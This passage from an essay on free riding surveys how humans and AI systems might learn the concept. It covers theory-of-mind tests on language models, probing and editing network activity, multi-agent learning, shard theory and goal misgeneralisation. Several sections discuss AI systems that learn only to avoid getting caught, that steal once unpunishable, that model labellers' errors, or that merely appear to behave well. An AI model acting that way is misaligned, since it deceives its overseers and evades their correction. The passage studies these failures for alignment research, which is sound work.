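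In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's language models could pass many tests of this kind. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. For example, when the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she would expect chocolate. The title of another 2023 paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. GPT-3.5 may similarly have been responding to the familiar form of the story.

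A model can sometimes predict what a character will do by ignoring what she knows and answering from the facts. One way to detect this is to write each story in two versions, one in which the character notices a change and one in which she doesn't. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) used such pairs. In one condition, LLaMA-65B had to predict what a character would do. It was right in 82 percent of stories where the character's belief was true and 47 percent where it was false, and it got both versions right in 45 percent of pairs. A model that always answered from the facts could get every true-belief story right and every false-belief story wrong, which would give it an average of 50 percent across stories but zero on complete pairs.

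Later models did much better. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with nearly 2,000 people on a set of psychological tests, and it matched or exceeded them on false beliefs and indirect requests. It seemed to fail at recognising faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Asked whether the speaker knew the remark would hurt, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't say. Asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered correctly. It could work out what the speaker probably knew, but tended not to commit to an answer.

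A model can also answer questions about beliefs correctly but fail to use the answers. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a set of stories called SimpleToM. In one story, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. GPT-4o could nearly always say that Mary didn't know about the mould. But it predicted characters' behaviour correctly in only 49.5 percent of stories, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable in 15.3 percent. Reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knew, and prompting it to reason about that answer, raised these scores to 93.5 and 94.7 percent.

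GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to current ones. The gap still matters for free riding, because judging whether someone deserves blame is the sort of task in which GPT-4o failed to account for what the person knew. A model might correctly answer that a man lost his food by accident and still recommend punishing him for bringing none.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues made a related criticism of belief tests in 2025. They distinguished predicting what a partner will do from adapting to that partner. In simple repeated games, several open models predicted their partners well but often failed to choose the best response, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. A model's correct answers about other people are therefore weak evidence of how it will treat them.

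There are fewer tests of intentions. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tested whether models that can process pictures could tell what the people or shapes in cartoons and ambiguous real-life scenes were trying to do. The models were better at this than at working out what a scene looked like from someone else's position. This isn't strange, since infants usually show some understanding of goals before they can take another person's visual perspective. But recognising what someone is trying to do is easier than recognising why someone has done nothing, because inaction gives an observer little evidence.

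### Reading and editing internal activity

A probe can find information that a network never uses. It can also detect something other than the intended concept. Stories in which a character has a true belief tend to contain words such as "sees" and "notices", so a probe for true beliefs might only be detecting those words. Interventions provide stronger evidence. If a network uses the activity that represents a character's belief, editing that activity should change the network's answers about the belief to match.

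In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used both methods on stories from the paired test on which LLaMA-65B had done poorly. With probes, they could tell from the activity of small language models whether a belief was true from a character's point of view, and whether it was true from the point of view of someone who had seen everything. When they pushed the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' scores on belief questions changed greatly. The probes had therefore probably found at least some information that the models use.

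Changing a score doesn't show how the network arrives at an answer. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied that process in 2025, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In their stories, two characters each filled a container with a drink, and each might or might not see what the other did. The researchers copied parts of the network's activity from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted. They concluded that the network marks each character, container and drink according to its order in the story, and uses these markers to look up the answer when asked a question. They also found that if the story says one character can see the other, the network adds a marker connecting them and uses it to update its representation of what the observer believes.

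This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of who knows what, at least in short stories with a fixed form. A real argument about who failed to help would involve many more people, some of them lying, and the same mechanism may not handle it.

Researchers have also intervened on models' representations of moral categories. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found directions in language models' activity that corresponded to honesty, morality and the pursuit of power. Training that shifted the activity along some of these directions changed how often the models chose immoral actions in text adventure games, so the models' representations of morality affected what they did.

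Such interventions, when large, can put a network into a state that would never occur naturally. Almost any large disturbance also changes some answers, so researchers can compare the intervention with a random one of the same size. It is also hard to know which concept an intervention has changed. A direction that separates moral from immoral acts might partly represent whether a text is pleasant, since pleasant text contains fewer crimes.

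For free riding, the most informative intervention would change only how a network represents a person's choice. Suppose a network is given a story in which Tom kept his tokens and Ben lost his, and researchers replace the activity representing Tom's choice with the corresponding activity for Ben. If the network uses a human-like concept, it should stop classifying Tom as a free rider but still output that he contributed nothing. If both answers change, the edit was too broad, and if neither changes, the researchers probably edited something the network doesn't use.

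### Agents that learn by playing

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents train in the same environment, and each usually learns from its own score. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents in a game where they collected apples and could temporarily knock each other out. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and attacked more often when apples were scarce. They could learn this without seeing each other as rivals or having any idea of what the other agent was like, because attacking improved their scores more when there were fewer apples.

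Another DeepMind game, Cleanup, is closer to the public goods game. Apples stop growing if a river becomes too dirty, and an agent can't collect apples while it cleans the river. Self-interested agents usually fail to keep the river clean. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues got more cleaning from agents whose reward included a penalty for earning more than the others. The free riders in Cleanup are usually also the richest, so an agent penalized for being richest can stop free riding without having any concept of it. This is similar to the earlier example, in which a network confused the richest player with the free rider.

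In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) describe three forms of social life that can shape learning agents. Animals or agents that merely live in a group can respond to whoever is nearby. In a relationship, it matters which individual they are dealing with, and cheating and its detection could drive each other to become more sophisticated. In a major evolutionary transition, such as the origin of multicellular life, the group itself becomes an individual and steers its members towards cooperation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also warn that systems in which designers arrange for agents to cooperate tend to be brittle and to generalise poorly to new situations.

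Experimenters could test whether an agent represents kinds of partner or only reacts to its latest payoff by comparing its forecasts for two partners who have both just withheld. Suppose, as in the earlier game, that half of all partners contribute with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The first partner contributed five times before withholding once. The second is a stranger who withheld in the only round so far. An agent that looks only at the last round will treat them alike. The odds that the first partner is a reliable contributor are 9⁵ × 1/9, or 6,561 to 1, while the odds for the stranger are 1 to 9. An agent that represents what its partners are like should therefore forecast a contribution with probability 0.9 from the first partner and 0.18 from the stranger.

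ToMnet, an early network described by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind in 2018, learned to predict how simple artificial agents would move around small grids. One part of the network summarised an agent's past behaviour, and another used the summary to predict what the agent would do in a new grid. The summaries came to group agents by their preferences and abilities, without any labels for these groups. ToMnet could also predict that an agent would go to where it had last seen an object, even if the object had since moved without the agent seeing.

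ToMnet shows that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of different kinds of agent, including blind and sighted ones, which is relevant to recognizing who is unable to do something. However, ToMnet only observed the agents and had no shared project with them. Whether an agent ignored an object because it didn't want it or because it couldn't see it mattered in training only when the difference helped with prediction.

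In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues trained agents that could remember earlier moves to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a wide variety of partners. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents learned to work out within a single series of rounds how their current partner was playing and to respond in the way that earned the most reward. This made them easy to exploit, because a partner could shape their behaviour with threats. But when two such agents met, each tried to shape the other, and this mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

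To succeed, these agents had to distinguish partners by strategy, so they did more than repeat whatever had worked in the last round. But a strategy in this game is only a pattern of moves. Every partner was always able to cooperate, so training gave the agents no reason to distinguish a partner who was unwilling to cooperate from one who was unable to.

Tests based on infant psychology come closer to this distinction. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, described in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), consists of animations of simple moving agents. A model sees eight episodes of an agent's behaviour and then has to judge whether a ninth is plausible. In one set of episodes, the agent can reach one object but not another, and the model should expect it to go to the one it can reach. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes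 a set of animations that includes constraints on the agent hidden from the observer.

A model that passes these tests has the beginnings of a concept of inability, because it distinguishes failing to reach something from not being interested in it. But the Bayesian theory of mind in the 2022 paper's title isn't evidence that a general-purpose network learns this concept. It assumes from the start that agents have goals and act to achieve them, which is much of what nativists think infants start with. The tests also don't involve groups, sharing benefits or blame.

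### Altruism learned from watching people

Agents can also learn social behaviour from human players. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 people in the US playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player made onion soup on one side of a kitchen. The chef on the other side, who was secretly a computer program, had to walk further for onions and kept asking for help. Players could help by leaving onions on a bridge between the two sides, but this took time away from making their own soup.

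In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a set of rewards that would explain it. They chose 18 numbers to describe each moment of the game, including where the player was and whether the other chef had an onion, and a small neural network learned the reward for each situation. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the model trained on Latino participants and 0.08 in the one trained on White participants.

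The first model's learned rewards also favoured sharing more strongly than the second's in six new kitchen layouts, without further training, so the models had not merely memorised a sequence of moves. The researchers had not told the models that sharing was good, but they had made sharing easy to notice by including the other chef's onion among the 18 numbers.

Oliveira and colleagues also tried the rewards in a game about money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. It received 1 for having money, 0.27 or 0.08 if the other agent had money, and a penalty of 1 for running out, so a step with nothing lowered its reward by 2. An agent that received 0.27 would gain from giving away its last unit only if this kept the other agent supplied for at least eight extra steps (2 / 0.27 ≈ 7.4). An agent that received 0.08 would need more than 25 extra steps.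 As expected, the agent with the higher value donated more often. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other had run out.

The researchers made the transfer from onions to money easier by replacing "has an onion" with "has the resource" themselves, so the agent did not have to discover that the two situations were alike. They also had no data on whether the human groups would differ in the donation game. The original difference between the groups may not be purely cultural, since 78 percent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 percent of the Latino participants.

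The agents also had no way to learn that people share more with partners who have helped them. In the second round, the players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them received onions from the program. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. But the researchers trained the agents only on the first round, and none of the 18 numbers recorded whether the other chef had ever helped. The agents learned how much to value another chef's success, but they did not acquire a concept of a cooperator or a free rider.

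### The unwilling-or-unable test for models

No published study seems to have given models the comparison that Delton and colleagues gave people, between someone who keeps the group's food and someone who loses it, though related work may exist under another name. Language models can use the term "free riding". *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini described its own plan in a public goods game that way. But using the term correctly for a player who contributes nothing doesn't show whether the model would also use it for a player who tried to contribute and failed.

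A first experiment could use pairs of new stories that differ only in why someone delivered nothing. For example, a computer on a shared network could refuse to lend its spare processing time in one story and have a broken connection in the other. This unusual setting would make it harder for a model to rely on familiar stories about lazy flatmates. In some stories, the usual wording should not match the facts. For instance, a man could claim that his bag tore, although another character saw him eating the food. A model would score a point only if it got both stories in a pair right.

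The questions should cover whom the model would trust and whom it would want on a team, as well as whether it labels someone a free rider, because participants in the 2012 experiments also distrusted free riders and wanted to punish them. Punishment needs a separate measure, since a model might recognise a free rider and still not punish him. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models designed to reason at length cooperate less and do less to enforce norms.

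The memory test from 2012 would be hard to repeat with a model, because it depends on people confusing faces, and a model can usually look back at the whole text. Researchers could instead compare the network's internal activity for each man. If the network sorts people as the human participants did, its activity should be more similar for two men who ate the food than for one who ate it and one who lost it, even after allowing for similar wording. The narrow intervention on Tom's choice would then test whether the network uses this difference.

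For agents without text, the experiment needs a game in which the difference between unwilling and unlucky players affects the agents' own rewards. In the earlier example, half of the low contributors were unwilling and became reliable for one round after a fine, while the other half were unlucky and lost their tokens whatever happened. Suppose a full contribution of 20 tokens returns 8 to the agent, and imposing a fine costs it 3. Fining an unwilling player raises the chance of a contribution from 0.1 to 0.9, so the agent gains 0.8 × 8 − 3 = 3.4 on average. If it fines an unlucky player, it loses 3. The agent therefore gains an average of 0.2 per low contributor if it fines them all, and 1.7 if it fines only the unwilling ones, so training would reward it for telling them apart.

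An agent that succeeds in that game might have learned to recognise players who respond to fines rather than players who are unwilling to contribute. The experimenters could add a rich player who keeps his tokens and ignores every fine, and a careless player who tries to contribute but loses tokens, and who protects them better after a fine. People would probably call only the rich player a free rider, but an agent that had learned who responds to fines would pick out the careless one. To find out which concept the agent had, the experimenters would need to test more than whom it fines. For example, they could let it choose partners for a later game in which no tokens can get lost.

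## How a learned concept becomes a goal

Knowing that someone is free riding doesn't by itself make a person want to stop it. An atheist may know what a church counts as blasphemy and not mind hearing it, and a swindler needs a good concept of trust to find people who will hand over their money. Yet most people do mind free riding. Fehr and Gächter's players paid to punish it, and Delton and colleagues' participants distrusted men whose free riding they had only read about. If people learn the concept of free riding, their motive to oppose it is hard to explain, because the genes that are supposed to attach the motive to the concept are in place before the concept is learned.

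### Why genes cannot simply point at a concept

In 2022, Alex Turner, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, used this difficulty in an argument about what evolution could have built into people. He first considered engineers who want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a roughly human concept of a tree. Nobody knows before training which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form, so the engineers can't write a program beforehand that reads the AI's estimate of how many trees there are and rewards it accordingly.

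Turner argued that genes face the same obstacle if the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts with mostly random local connections and learns its model of the world. A girl's concept of death will probably form in a different place in her cortex than her brother's does in his. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that is active exactly when she thinks about death, so they can't attach fear directly to the thought. Turner believed that genes also couldn't detect other thoughts, such as the thought that someone is scamming you. If he is right, Cosmides's proposed mechanism for detecting cheats can't work by genes attaching anger directly to a child's learned concept of a cheat.

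Genes can hardwire a response to sensory input because nerves from the eye arrive in predictable places. Turner accepted that genes could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. More abstract values would have to develop from such simple circuits and general learning. Genes would still influence those values, much as programmers influence everything a network learns without knowing which units will represent trees.

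Turner argued that people blind from birth develop a very different brain layout but still care about other people. This counts against the idea that every brain might put the concept of a person in roughly the same place relative to its detectors for edges and shapes, where a circuit could look for it. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss the concept in the brains of people blind from birth, so it can't be the main reason people care about one another.

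Turner has become less sure of his conclusion. In August 2022, he gave a 3 percent chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought. In October 2024, he raised this to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a training method that can confine what a network learns about a topic to a chosen part of the network. If genes can steer learning in a similar way, some concepts may have a roughly predictable location in the brain.

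### From crude rewards to values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes the same difficulty as a symbol grounding problem. In his account, the cortex stores what a person knows as a vast number of unlabelled patterns. One of them might represent Jun saying that Xiu finds you attractive. Hearing this is pleasant, so the older parts of the brain that produce rewards must somehow respond to the right pattern. Byrnes concludes that evolution found a solution, but doubts it can be very specific. He argues that no gene could make people want social status in particular, just as no change to the code that trains an image classifier could leave it confused only about the tyres of one model of car.

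He proposes instead a broad innate drive that rewards people when others think well of them. The drive would lead people to seek status and credit, follow norms and enforce them, so anger at free riders would be one of its several effects. It would also produce pride, because people can imagine the approval of someone they admire, which would explain how they can stand up for a principle that everyone around them scorns. Pride makes the theory hard to test, because even someone who punished a free rider in secret might be imagining someone's approval.

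Shard theory describes how simple rewards could build up values. Turner developed it with Quintin Pope, drawing heavily on Byrnes's ideas. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. When the friend is nearby, the shard pushes the person towards spending time together.

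For free riding, the difficulty is which thoughts get the credit. Suppose a girl complains about another child at tidying-up time, an adult agrees with her, and she receives a reward of 1. Three thoughts are active whenever this happens: he did nothing, he chose to do nothing, and an adult is watching. In a standard model of reward learning, each active thought has a weight $w_i$, and each reward changes it by

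$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\Big(r - \sum_{j} w_j\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, and the sum covers the active thoughts. If all the weights start at zero, each ends up at 1/3. With an adult watching, the girl now has an urge of 2/3 to complain about a child who was too ill to help. She has the same urge to complain about a lazy one when no adult is there.

Further experience can separate the three thoughts. If complaints about ill children go unrewarded, and complaints about lazy ones succeed even without an adult, all the weight moves to "he chose to do nothing". Without that experience, her motive remains a mixture of all three. If she has no concept of choosing, the weight can only go to the other two thoughts, so she complains about the ill child as strongly as about the lazy one. Shard theory can explain how a reward for something simple comes to support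 an abstract value, but only if she already has the right concept and her experience happens to separate it from the other thoughts.

A shard is also less than a goal. Pope and Turner say most shards are about as goal-directed as bacteria or thermostats. If a girl's shards only make her complain when she sees idleness, she is reacting to free riding. She is trying to reduce it when her shards shape her plans, for example by leading her to suggest a rota.

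### Picking out a concept by example

One commenter on Turner's argument replied that genes don't need to encode where a concept is in the brain, because they could encode examples that identify it. In his deliberately crude illustration, genes encode a few pictures of trees and a procedure for finding the brain cell that responds to them most. The examples could be rough, since learning would already have determined what the concept covers. Death might be identified as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. This method would work despite cultural differences, because people agree that a dead lion can't attack whether or not they believe in ghosts.

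Turner thought such schemes were possible but, like many clever untested proposals for AI, likely to fail in practice. Severe illness and the inability to act are also learned concepts, so genes would first have to find those. Another critic pointed out that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad, whereas an innate pointer should make them fear death as soon as they understand it. People can fear things without an innate fear of them, and they may fear death simply because it would prevent everything else they want.

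The same test would work for free riding. Researchers could record when children first distinguish people who are unwilling to help from people who are unable to, and when they first resent the unwilling. If children always began to resent the unwilling as soon as they could make the distinction, however adults behaved, then genes probably have some way of locating the concept. Shard theory instead predicts a delay that depends on how the child's earlier complaints were rewarded.

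Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* that a designer can build a mechanism for finding a concept in a network without knowing how the network will represent it. Their motivating example was a beaver that was raised in a house and built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught. A fixed connection from seeing branches to stacking would not explain this, since the house had no branches.

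In their experiment, the network received English Wikipedia as a sequence of pictures, one per letter, without spaces or punctuation. It had to respond to the word "fnord", which characters in a series of novels fear by instinct. The researchers shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way and gave the network no labels for the letters. The pictures were handwritten letters in one version and photographs in another, with apples standing for A, aquarium fish for B, and so on.

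The only built-in knowledge about letters was a table of how often each one follows each of the others in English. For example, T is followed by H about 14 percent of the time. The network looked at two successive pictures and guessed a letter for each. The table turned the first guess into a prediction for the second picture:

$$d_{i+1,y} = \sum_x e_{i,x}\,P(y \mid x)$$

Here $e_{i,x}$ is the network's probability that picture $i$ shows letter $x$, $P(y \mid x)$ comes from the table, and $d_{i+1,y}$ is the predicted probability that the next picture shows $y$. Training pushed the network's direct guesses towards these predictions. A network could achieve this by giving the same answer to every picture, so the loss also required each prediction to single out the right picture from the rest of the batch:

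$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}\frac{d_{i,j}\,e_{i,j}}{\sum_{k} e_{k,j}}$$

where $B$ is the batch and $j$ runs over the 26 letters.

On new pictures, half of which spelled "fnord", the system was right 99.88 percent of the time with handwriting and 85.49 percent with photographs. It did almost as well, on average, with 2,000 other trigger words, some of which never occurred in training. When the researchers built in only each letter's frequency, accuracy fell to between 64 and 69 percent for handwriting and to about chance for photographs. Some letters, such as L and H, are almost equally common, so frequency alone can't distinguish them. The table works because it describes relationships, which stay the same whatever the letters look like.

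This is good evidence that a built-in mechanism could find a learned concept, but much weaker evidence about brains. Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters to pictures, so the researchers trained 64 networks and kept the best, while a child has only one brain. The table for 26 letters has 676 entries, but a similar table for 30,000 words would have 900 million, which at one byte per entry is more than the roughly 750 megabytes in the human genome. Genes would need a far more compact description of how people behave to find the concept of a free rider in the same way.

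The system also only detects its trigger and has no way to act. Pickett and colleagues suggest attaching a reward to the detector, but they did not do so. They mention that the near-universal human wish for acceptance might be innate in this way, or that children might instead derive it from simpler drives such as hunger.

### What heritability can settle

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cites behaviour genetics, which compares twins, adopted children and other relatives to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 0.4. One study found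 that the heritability of helpful behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven, whereas he thinks shard theory should predict a decrease as children gain experience.

Miller also rejected the argument about where concepts form. Genes can build a heart without access to the design of a finished one. They influence development, and natural selection keeps the variants that work, so he saw no reason evolution couldn't produce a fear of death in the same way. But this comparison leaves out what makes Turner's problem difficult, because a heart grows in a predictable place and doesn't have to connect to something each person learns separately.

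Pope said he expects genes to account for about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including their values. Shard theory is about how genes produce those differences. Byrnes argued that people whose innate rewards differ will gradually find the ideas and ways of living that suit them, which would make heritability increase with age. For example, someone predisposed to authoritarian politics may not hear the case for it until he leaves home.

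We therefore can't use heritability to decide between these theories. Miller's list of heritable traits includes whether people vote, but genes could influence voting without encoding anything about elections, by affecting how much people enjoy company or dislike conflict. Miller makes a better point when he warns against concluding that evolution couldn't have built something just because no one can yet see how.

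### Labels and the people who write them

AI developers have an advantage over genes because they can examine a network after it has formed its concepts and then train it further on labelled examples. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers whether this might be enough to give an AI human values without any special effort. He distinguishes learning a concept from pointing to it. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values, but nobody would know how to find them. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they rely on summaries. Researchers have found that some represent trees with a single unit or a simple pattern of activity. Wentworth estimated a 70 percent chance that systems trained to predict would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

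Developers would then have to direct the system towards that representation. One reviewer compares this to meeting a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points at two power sockets. You'd assume he meant "socket", not "place you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver". Likewise, a network might need only a few examples of free riders to select a concept it already has.

Labels record what the labellers thought, so if the labellers make systematic mistakes, a network can predict the labels better by modelling the labellers than by using the correct concept. Wentworth hopes the labels might be too noisy for the network to learn to do this. It would then use its existing concept of human values as a "proxy for our proxy". The labels would have to be good enough for training to select that concept, but not good enough for the network to learn how people produced them. He warns that there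 may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions.

As a network gets more labels, modelling the labellers' mistakes can become a better strategy than using the correct concept. As an invented example, suppose labellers pick out free riders, but a clever excuse fools them in 4 percent of cases, and they make random slips in 10 percent of all cases. Modelling which excuses work would let the network encode each label in about 0.094 fewer bits than using the correct concept. If that model takes 200 more bits to describe, it makes up the difference after about 2,100 labels. With random slips in 30 percent of cases, the saving falls to about 0.019 bits per label, so it would take nearly 11,000 labels. Collecting more labels from the same people could therefore make the system worse. Gradient descent doesn't literally count bits this way, but a bias towards simplicity could have a similar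 effect.

For free riding, there may be no amount of training data that favours the intended concept. If the labellers see only how many tokens arrive, they will label anyone who delivered little a free rider, and the network probably represents "delivered little" already. Modelling these labellers then takes no extra description, so even a few labelled examples of unlucky players would favour the wrong rule.

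Wentworth gave this second step a 10 to 20 percent chance of success if the first succeeded, and the whole route about 10 percent. Developers could try many kinds of training and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, but this would also favour systems that were good at appearing to behave well. He thought that if the route worked, the result would be unusually good, because the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and could help design its successors.

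Another reviewer restates the argument more cautiously, saying that learning from unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels a system needs, but that it still needs some labels and some account of how they relate to what people value. The reviewer who used the sockets also doubts that "human values", as people use the phrase, would be a good target. An AI that pursued them might produce many public displays of virtue but do little to improve anyone's life.

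### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing"

Children learn from adults whose judgements are just as imperfect, and most of them come to care about more than the adults' reactions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, why an AI shouldn't do the same. They discussed a child whose parents punish him for stealing, and who could learn either not to steal or only not to get caught. Most people acquire at least some genuine aversion to stealing, and a few would keep it even if they had absolute power. Alexander understood Yudkowsky to predict that an AI would learn only to avoid getting caught, and would steal once nobody could punish it.

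Yudkowsky replied that children have help from innate structure. Some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather, but the cold contains no instructions for making fur. Growing a coat only when it's cold takes more innate machinery than always growing one. In his view, a moral upbringing works the same way: it prompts children to assemble their morality from parts that evolution supplied. An AI without those parts could have the same upbringing and turn out quite differently.

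Alexander suggested a way for a child to learn honesty without any such parts. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", but he is so bad at judging when he is safe that the second rule keeps getting him into trouble. He settles on the first and never reconsiders it. Suppose a stolen cookie is worth 1 to him, a punishment costs him 5, and adults catch him with probability $q$ when he thinks he is safe. Each theft then brings him an average of

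$$1 - 5q$$

If adults catch him half the time, he loses an average of 1.5 per cookie. By the time he is 15 and they catch him one time in ten, he would gain an average of 0.5, but he may have stopped trying long before. An AI that could already tell when people were watching it would never go through the early stage of being caught often.

Yudkowsky accepted that children could learn some rules like this, such as never pressing a certain red button. He thought stealing was different because people have so many instincts about cheating, and he cited people's success at finding cheats in the selection task. The language models' results on that task make people's success poor support for his claim.

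Yudkowsky also argued that evolution searches differently from gradient descent. He estimated that only about 7.5 megabytes of the genome describe how to wire the brain's 100 trillion connections, so evolution had to build social instincts with little genetic information, out of whatever was already there. Like Soares, he thought empathy came from the machinery that people already used to predict others. A small change to that machinery could make them wince when someone else drops a rock on his foot. Gradient descent instead adjusts an enormous number of connections directly, so Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should arrive at the same solution.

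Alexander then asked whether engineers could copy the brain's initial structure, give the copy a child's experience, and get the same result. Yudkowsky said no, partly because that experience isn't in a form that gradient descent can use. Alexander decided that he had confused two processes, evolution and childhood learning, which happen separately in people but together in an AI.

Several commenters thought Alexander had been right the first time. They compared evolution to the engineers who design a network and its training code, and childhood to the training. Evolution affects a child only through the brain and rewards it gave her, so exact copies of her brain, rewards and experience should produce the same result, whatever process designed them. Byrnes thinks the 7.5 megabytes contain learning rules, network designs and reward functions, much like the code that AI engineers write. In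 *Foom & Doom 2*, he lists the evolution analogy among three disagreements that help explain why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

The commenters' comparison removes one reason to think engineers couldn't reproduce human morality, but it doesn't explain how they could. Nobody knows which innate structures matter, and an ordinary language model wouldn't have them by accident. Another commenter wondered whether training might favour honesty anyway, because a liar has to keep his story consistent with everything else that people can check. This could help when trainers check often, but less when they see only the final answer.

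Byrnes also questioned whether early lessons last. He thinks people keep adjusting to whatever their own brains find rewarding, and parents control few of those rewards. They can withhold dessert now and then, but a child who enjoys defiance may reward herself for defiant thoughts hundreds of times a day. Some adults fall back into old family roles when they visit their parents, which suggests that much of what people learn depends on the company they are in. Unlike parents, AI developers can write the reward function themselves. But if the AI goes on learning after training, and its new rewards depend on what people notice, it may lose an early aversion to stealing and learn to avoid getting caught instead.

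## Why a goal that fits the training can be the wrong one

Suppose developers train an agent to police a public goods game. It sees what each player contributed, along with a reliable note about anyone who was ill or had lost their tokens, and it can penalise any player. It earns 1 point for each free rider it penalises and loses 2 for each penalised player who was unable to contribute. Of every 100 non-contributors it meets in training, 99 are free riders and one was unable to contribute.

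The agent might learn the intended goal of penalising free riders, or it might learn to penalise everyone who contributes nothing. The second is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to the same acts as the intended goal in training but not everywhere. Here the two goals differ on one non-contributor in 100. The developers then use the agent in a poorer community, where 40 of every 100 non-contributors cannot pay. The table shows the agent's reward per 100 non-contributors.

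| Setting | Penalise only free riders | Penalise every non-contributor | Penalise nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (1 in 100 unable) | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| New community (40 in 100 unable) | 60 | −20 | 0 |

In training, the proxy is right 99 times in 100, so an agent that follows it earns nearly all of the available reward. In the new community, the proxy is wrong 40 times in 100, and the agent would do less harm switched off. The agent still identifies non-contributors perfectly and never forgets a penalty. Researchers call the change between the two settings a distribution shift, and the agent's failure is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

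### A formal definition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the failure mathematically. Their main subject is how to train AI systems to report honestly what they believe, but the definitions apply to trained agents in general. A utility function $U$ scores outcomes according to the training objective, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing acts from what the agent observes. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the distributions of situations available for training. Training is ambiguous between $U$ and some other utility function $\tilde U$ if the same policies are best for both throughout training:

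$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal{S}$$

The other function, $\tilde U$, diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts optimally by $U$ in training but, under the new distribution, acts optimally by some $\tilde U$ and very badly by $U$.

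For the penalising agent, the proxy only nearly fits the training. The agent can see the note about the one player in 100 who was unable to pay, and the best policy spares that player under the intended goal but not under the proxy. The developers could accidentally make both goals fit equally well by leaving the notes blank during training. The agent would then have no way to identify the exception, and penalising everyone would be the best policy under either goal, with an average reward of 0.97 per non-contributor. The difference between the goals would matter only once the notes appeared. A situation in which the intended goal and a proxy require different acts is called a distinguishing case.

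Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, and the training procedure might produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it might produce one that misgeneralises. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem shows that good performance in training doesn't guarantee good generalisation, but not how often misgeneralisation occurs, because real training procedures have inductive biases that make some of these agents far more likely than others.

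A network can learn to predict its labellers' mistakes, as the last section described. Friedl and colleagues show that a similar failure is possible even if the labellers make no mistakes in training. If they would make mistakes in other situations, a training procedure that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may still produce one that predicts their verdicts. For example, the penalising agent could learn to penalise whoever the supervisor would take for a free rider. This goal fits a flawless set of labels but fails when a convincing liar joins the game and fools the supervisor.

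### Incompetence and badly chosen rewards

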